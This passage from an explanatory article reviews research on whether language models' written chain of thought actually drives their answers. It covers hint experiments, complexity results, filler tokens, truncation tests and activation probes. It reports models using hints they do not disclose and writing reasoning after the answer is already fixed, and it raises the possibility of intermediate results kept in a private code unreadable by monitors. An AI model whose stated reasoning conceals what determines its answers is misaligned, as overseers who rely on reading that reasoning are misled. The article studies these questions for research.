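Zaman and Srivastava measured the indirect effect by pairing a question, without its hint, with reasoning the model wrote when the hint was present. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the influence must have come through the text. With the hint about a Stanford professor, they found a clear indirect effect for all three small models on all three question sets, using only reasoning that never mentioned the hint. The direct effect was often about as large. When the hint was metadata containing the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

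They also found that disclosure can depend on how many responses are sampled. When they drew 16 responses that had each followed the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint in at least one of them nearly 90 per cent of the time. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent, and extra attempts made little difference with the other kinds of hint. This suggests that in some cases the model can report the hint but doesn't always do so, which is little help to someone who reads only one response. Their automated judge found only 31 per cent of disclosures, but their conclusions held when they repeated the other tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint.

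Disclosure and use can change separately, so Anthropic's plateau can't show whether outcome rewards stopped making the model use its reasoning. But an indirect effect doesn't show that the reasoning steps produced the answer. If the hint determines the answer inside the network and the model then writes "so the answer is B", that sentence will raise the probability of B when researchers insert the text after the same question without the hint. Researchers could find out how much of the indirect effect came from the earlier steps by deleting the sentence that states the answer and measuring the effect again.

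## Which questions force the answer through the written steps?

Training allows a model to ignore its written reasoning when it can compute the answer well enough directly. It can't do so on questions that take more dependent steps than the network can carry out before producing a token. Under widely believed assumptions, such questions exist for every network of fixed depth. In practice, models need written steps on questions with far fewer dependent steps than the theory requires, and the threshold depends on the model as well as the question.

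### How many steps fit before one token?

Most language models are transformers, which pass the activations at every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use the results of the layer below at the current token and at earlier ones. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the calculation has to move up through the layers and finish by the top one. A longer question adds tokens, which the network processes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

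Writing down an intermediate result gets round this limit. The token that comes out at the top of the stack goes back in at the bottom, and the next run of the network can start from it. For example, a model could follow instructions for rearranging five cups like this:

| Instruction | Row of cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the first to the end | A C D E B |
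| Swap the first two | C A D E B |
| Move the first to the end | A D E B C |

The model needs only the row above and one instruction to write each row, however long the list is. If it writes A C D B E after the second instruction and applies the rest correctly, it ends with the wrong row, A D B E C. A model that can't work out the final row internally has to rely on the rows it wrote, so its answer will be wrong too.

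Mathematicians call this composing permutations, and it is hard to shorten because the order matters. Reversing the first two instructions gives C B D E A instead of the table's A C D E B, so the network can't just count the swaps. Counting does work for some long lists, such as a series of flips of a light switch. The light ends up changed only if the number of flips is odd, and a network can count the flips in parallel.

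### What researchers have proved

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates which problems a transformer can solve to the number of tokens it may write before answering a question of length n. The first row of the table comes from earlier work.

| Written tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰ |
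| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with about log n of memory |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cup problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than a power of n and the gates can take majority votes. The other rows follow from a general result, where t is the number of written tokens:

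TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), ignoring logarithmic factors on the right

The left half means that for any computation a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) can do in t steps, some transformer can do it with t written tokens. The right half means that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the network's numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length. For the left half, they also assume that attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects, that a token doesn't attend to itself, and that the network can normalise part of its activations separately. The claim that about n tokens add computational power also depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, the class that contains the cup problem. Most complexity theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

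*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes transformers that store numbers in a fixed number of bits and round after every operation, which is closer to real hardware. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority votes. With T written steps, it can compute anything a circuit with T gates can, provided that the dimension of its token vectors grows with log n. About n steps are therefore enough to compose n permutations of five items, a problem outside AC⁰.

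Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks: modular addition, composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating logic circuits. One layer was enough for the light-switch problem, which is a case of modular addition. On the other three tasks, transformers without written steps needed a great many layers or failed altogether, while transformers with written steps needed only a few layers to succeed. The general picture has held up since, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

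The theorems don't give a limit for a particular model, because they concern lists that grow without end. A network can combine the cup instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 instructions takes only ten such rounds, so a network with dozens of layers might have enough layers to complete them.

Real models do far worse. Without written steps, the models Xin tested performed at chance on puzzles with four or more swaps. The theorems don't explain this failure, because Xin's puzzles had only four boxes and a circuit of fixed depth can compose permutations of four items. The theorems establish which networks exist, but not which of them training finds. Xu and colleagues' results on path-star graphs likewise suggest that difficulty in learning limits models long before the number of layers does.

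### When extra tokens help without readable content

A model can need extra tokens even when their content doesn't matter. If a row of dots separates the question from the answer, the network processes each dot through all its layers, and the answer can draw on those activations. The dots therefore make room for more computation in parallel. But because the dots are the same whatever the network computes, they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so they can't lengthen a chain of dependent steps.

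Early tests found little benefit from filler. Lanham and colleagues tried dots in 2023, and accuracy fell slightly on two sets of questions, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues got filler to help, but only with the right training. When they trained on a mix of filler sequences and reasoning adapted to each problem, filler gave no improvement over the baseline on problems of length 12 and 14. At length 10, one model got more than 95 per cent right, but it still scored 93.0 per cent with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly used them.

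More recent models can benefit from filler after seeing a few examples in the prompt. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tests DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models, on tasks with one or more intermediate values. The models had to answer without written reasoning, and the table shows the percentage they got right.

| Model and task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, adding two facts | 21.1 | 24.1 |
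| Kimi K2, adding two facts | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek V3, two-step letter positions | 61 | 70 |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected from the architecture, because activations at those tokens can't depend on a question that comes later. The paper also cites Greenblatt, who found similar gains in commercial models on harder tasks. The gains in the table are evidence that models can use extra tokens for hidden calculations. But the gains are modest and the tasks are short, so they aren't evidence that dots could replace a long derivation.

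In the first column, where the two models had no written reasoning or filler, they correctly answered about a quarter of the addition questions and six in ten of the letter questions. Both models can therefore answer many questions that seem to need an intermediate step without writing that step down.

A question with a long chain of dependent steps can force the answer to depend on tokens that carry the intermediate results, but those tokens don't have to be readable as steps. A model could record the results in a private code and calculate the answer just as well. Lanham and colleagues looked for such codes by having a language model reword the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so their model's gains from written reasoning probably didn't come from information hidden in the wording.

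### Truncation and mistakes on eight sets of questions

Lanham and colleagues provided an early baseline for how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning across different questions. Their 175-billion-parameter model wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. The last two columns show how often cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake changed the answer, averaged over all positions, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

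| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Changed by truncation | Changed by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
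| ARC Challenge (science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The answers depended most on the written reasoning on tasks where the model was least accurate without it. On LogiQA, however, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, presumably because reasoning can easily change a low-confidence answer from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

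An inserted mistake can change the model's answer even when the new answer doesn't follow from the altered reasoning. In one algebra question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2 per cent. The inserted mistake changed 24 to 20. The model correctly carried this through to 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and then chose 4.67 per cent. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, although 7.2 is slightly closer to 6.

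"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" used a simpler measure to study model size: how often a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, perhaps because they weren't able to use it. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, answers stayed the same more often for larger models and for easier sums. Whether a question needs written steps therefore depends on the model answering it.

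### Does an unchanged answer just reflect accuracy?

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, object that this simpler measure may reflect a model's accuracy more than how it uses its reasoning, because two correct answers to the same multiple-choice question are always the same.

A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model answers four-option questions once with reasoning and once without, and is right with probability a each time. If its errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, its two answers match with probability

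a² + (1 − a)² / 3

This is 33 per cent when a is 0.5 and 81 per cent when a is 0.9. The second model gives the same answer far more often, even if it works out its answer from the text whenever there is text.

Bentham and colleagues repeated the experiment with three families of open models. The smallest models often gave the same answer twice because they tended to choose a particular letter, such as A. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the options, measured how often a model still chose the same letter, and divided the original score by that rate. The original score had almost no linear relation to accuracy (R² = 0.025), but the corrected score had a strong one (R² = 0.74).

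Some of that correlation's strength comes from the correction itself. A model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25/0.25 = 1. A perfectly accurate model still picks the right option when its letter changes, so it repeats a letter only about a quarter of the time and scores 1/0.25 = 4. The corrected score would therefore rise with accuracy however the model used its reasoning. But the basic objection doesn't depend on this correlation, because it also follows from the calculation above.

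Bentham and colleagues suggest that a capable model may store the knowledge behind each step in its weights and use it even when it writes no steps. Its written steps might then correctly describe a calculation that it could also do internally. They propose testing this by finding where a model stores that knowledge, altering it, and checking whether the answer changes.

### Easy and hard questions in large reasoning models

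*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compares what a model's activations reveal about its final answer with what its text reveals. The study tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond questions, which require several steps of graduate-level science.

The researchers used three methods to predict the model's final answer partway through its reasoning. A probe predicted the answer from the model's activations. Forced answering interrupted the model and made it choose an option. A monitor, another language model, read the text so far and named the answer the text pointed to, or reported that it pointed to none.

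On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, well before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the monitor's accuracy rose and how fast each of the other two did:

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
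|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means the text reveals the answer at about the same pace as the network settles on it. DeepSeek-R1 comes close to this on the hard questions, but GPT-OSS doesn't.

In one MMLU response, the probe assigned over 90 per cent confidence to one meaning of "New World Order" from the start. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The answer seems to have been fixed before the model wrote these steps. In another response, the probe's top prediction was at first an answer based on Python 2, an older version of the programming language. The prediction changed when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

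Boppana and colleagues also counted the points where the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. These points occurred 0.020 times per step in those responses and 0.045 times per step in the others. The abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is too strong for a difference of about two to one.

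The timing of backtracking is even less clear. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked about twice as often soon after a shift in the probe's reading as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, backtracking tended to come before the shift. The results also varied considerably with how much text counted as "soon after". Backtracking may therefore indicate real uncertainty in a response as a whole, but it doesn't reliably mark when the network changes its answer.

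If the answer is already settled, the remaining reasoning is unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues stopped responses once the probe was confident enough and used the probe's answer as the final one. They report saving up to 80 per cent of tokens on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. Elsewhere, they report settings that kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy while saving 68 per cent of tokens on MMLU and 50 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. In both cases, the models could do without a larger share of their text on MMLU, which has the easier questions.

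### Do later steps matter less?

A model that needs some of its reasoning may not need all of it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* examines this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers corrupted one step, removed everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. A score of 100 means the preference disappeared, and a negative score means it grew.

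On grade-school arithmetic, the three models' average scores were 96.7, 96.1 and 61.5. On a logic task, two models had positive scores, but Gemma 2 9B scored −52.5 while getting 99 per cent of the problems right. Gemma evidently didn't need the correct steps on that task, and it did better when the researchers corrupted them.

The paper reports that a step's influence peaks 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain, at a point it calls the reasoning horizon, and then declines. Its results vary more than that range. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic, but on the logic task it came at the last of 16 steps for two of the three models, so no decline could follow.

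The method also makes a decline hard to interpret. A mistake near the end comes after more correct reasoning, so it may have little effect simply because the earlier steps had already determined the answer. This can happen even when the model depends completely on its reasoning.

### Recovering from an altered step

A model can also keep its answer after an inserted mistake because it corrects the mistake. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve. They altered each model's reasoning at one of five points, removed the reasoning after it, and let the model continue eight times. Some alterations were harmless, such as a correct step from another model. Others added a false fact, a wrong step or a paragraph from Wikipedia.

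In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight attempts. The smallest model recovered least well, and early alterations did more damage than late ones.

One problem asks for a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its original value when a 5 is written in front of it. The inserted step falsely claimed that multiplying a two-digit number by 9 always gives 10 less than putting a 5 in front of it. The model had to process this claim to reject it. It generated "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the question and set up the correct equation, which gives 64.

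The wider results also point to correction. In unaltered reasoning, about 15 per cent of sentences expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. In eight of the nine models, a false fact made the reasoning 11 to 66 per cent longer, while a correct step from another model added at most 14 per cent. If the models had been ignoring the altered step, its truth shouldn't have made this difference. (The ninth model wrote about five times as much after either.)

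Rewording all the reasoning up to the chosen point, without changing its meaning, lowered accuracy most consistently. The rewording removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine also wrote less. Rewording had almost no effect on Lanham and colleagues' model, but these models are affected by the style of their reasoning as well as its content.

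Recovery still doesn't prove that the answer came through the written steps. A model that has already computed the right answer could detect a mistake because it conflicts with that answer, then write a correction that leads back to it. Or the model could find the mistake by checking it against the question and the earlier steps, which von Recum and colleagues usually left intact. Testing the model on problems it can't solve without writing could separate these explanations, because it would have no answer of its own to compare.

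### How the boundary moves

As models become able to do more steps internally, the written steps they need become fewer and further apart. Suppose a question takes n dependent steps and a model can do m of them before it has to write a token. It must then record at least

⌈n/m⌉ − 1

intermediate results, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a list of 24 cup instructions, a model that can do one step at a time has to write 23 rows before the answer. One that can do four needs five rows, one that can do eight needs two, and one that can do 24 needs none.

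All four models might still write out every row. If an experimenter corrupted a random row in the third model's reasoning, it could easily be one the model didn't need, even though the model couldn't answer without the other rows. So part of a chain of thought can become decoupled from the answer while the chain as a whole remains necessary. The formula counts only what the model must write, and a model may use more than that. But as the direct route improves, an outcome reward also does less to encourage this extra use.

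Boppana and colleagues' comparison of model sizes is consistent with this. On the same MMLU questions, their probe could decode the full DeepSeek-R1's final answer early in the reasoning. For a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. In models stronger than DeepSeek-R1, which they didn't test, answers to GPQA-Diamond questions may also become decodable earlier.

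To find out whether a question still forces a particular model to use written steps, researchers have to test that model without them, and preferably also with filler text in their place. If the model can answer without the steps, making the question more obscure may not help, because the model may have memorised the obscure fact. Adding more steps that depend on earlier ones is more reliable. A model that can follow 24 instructions for rearranging cups without writing anything down may still fail on 240, and then it has to write down some of the intermediate arrangements.
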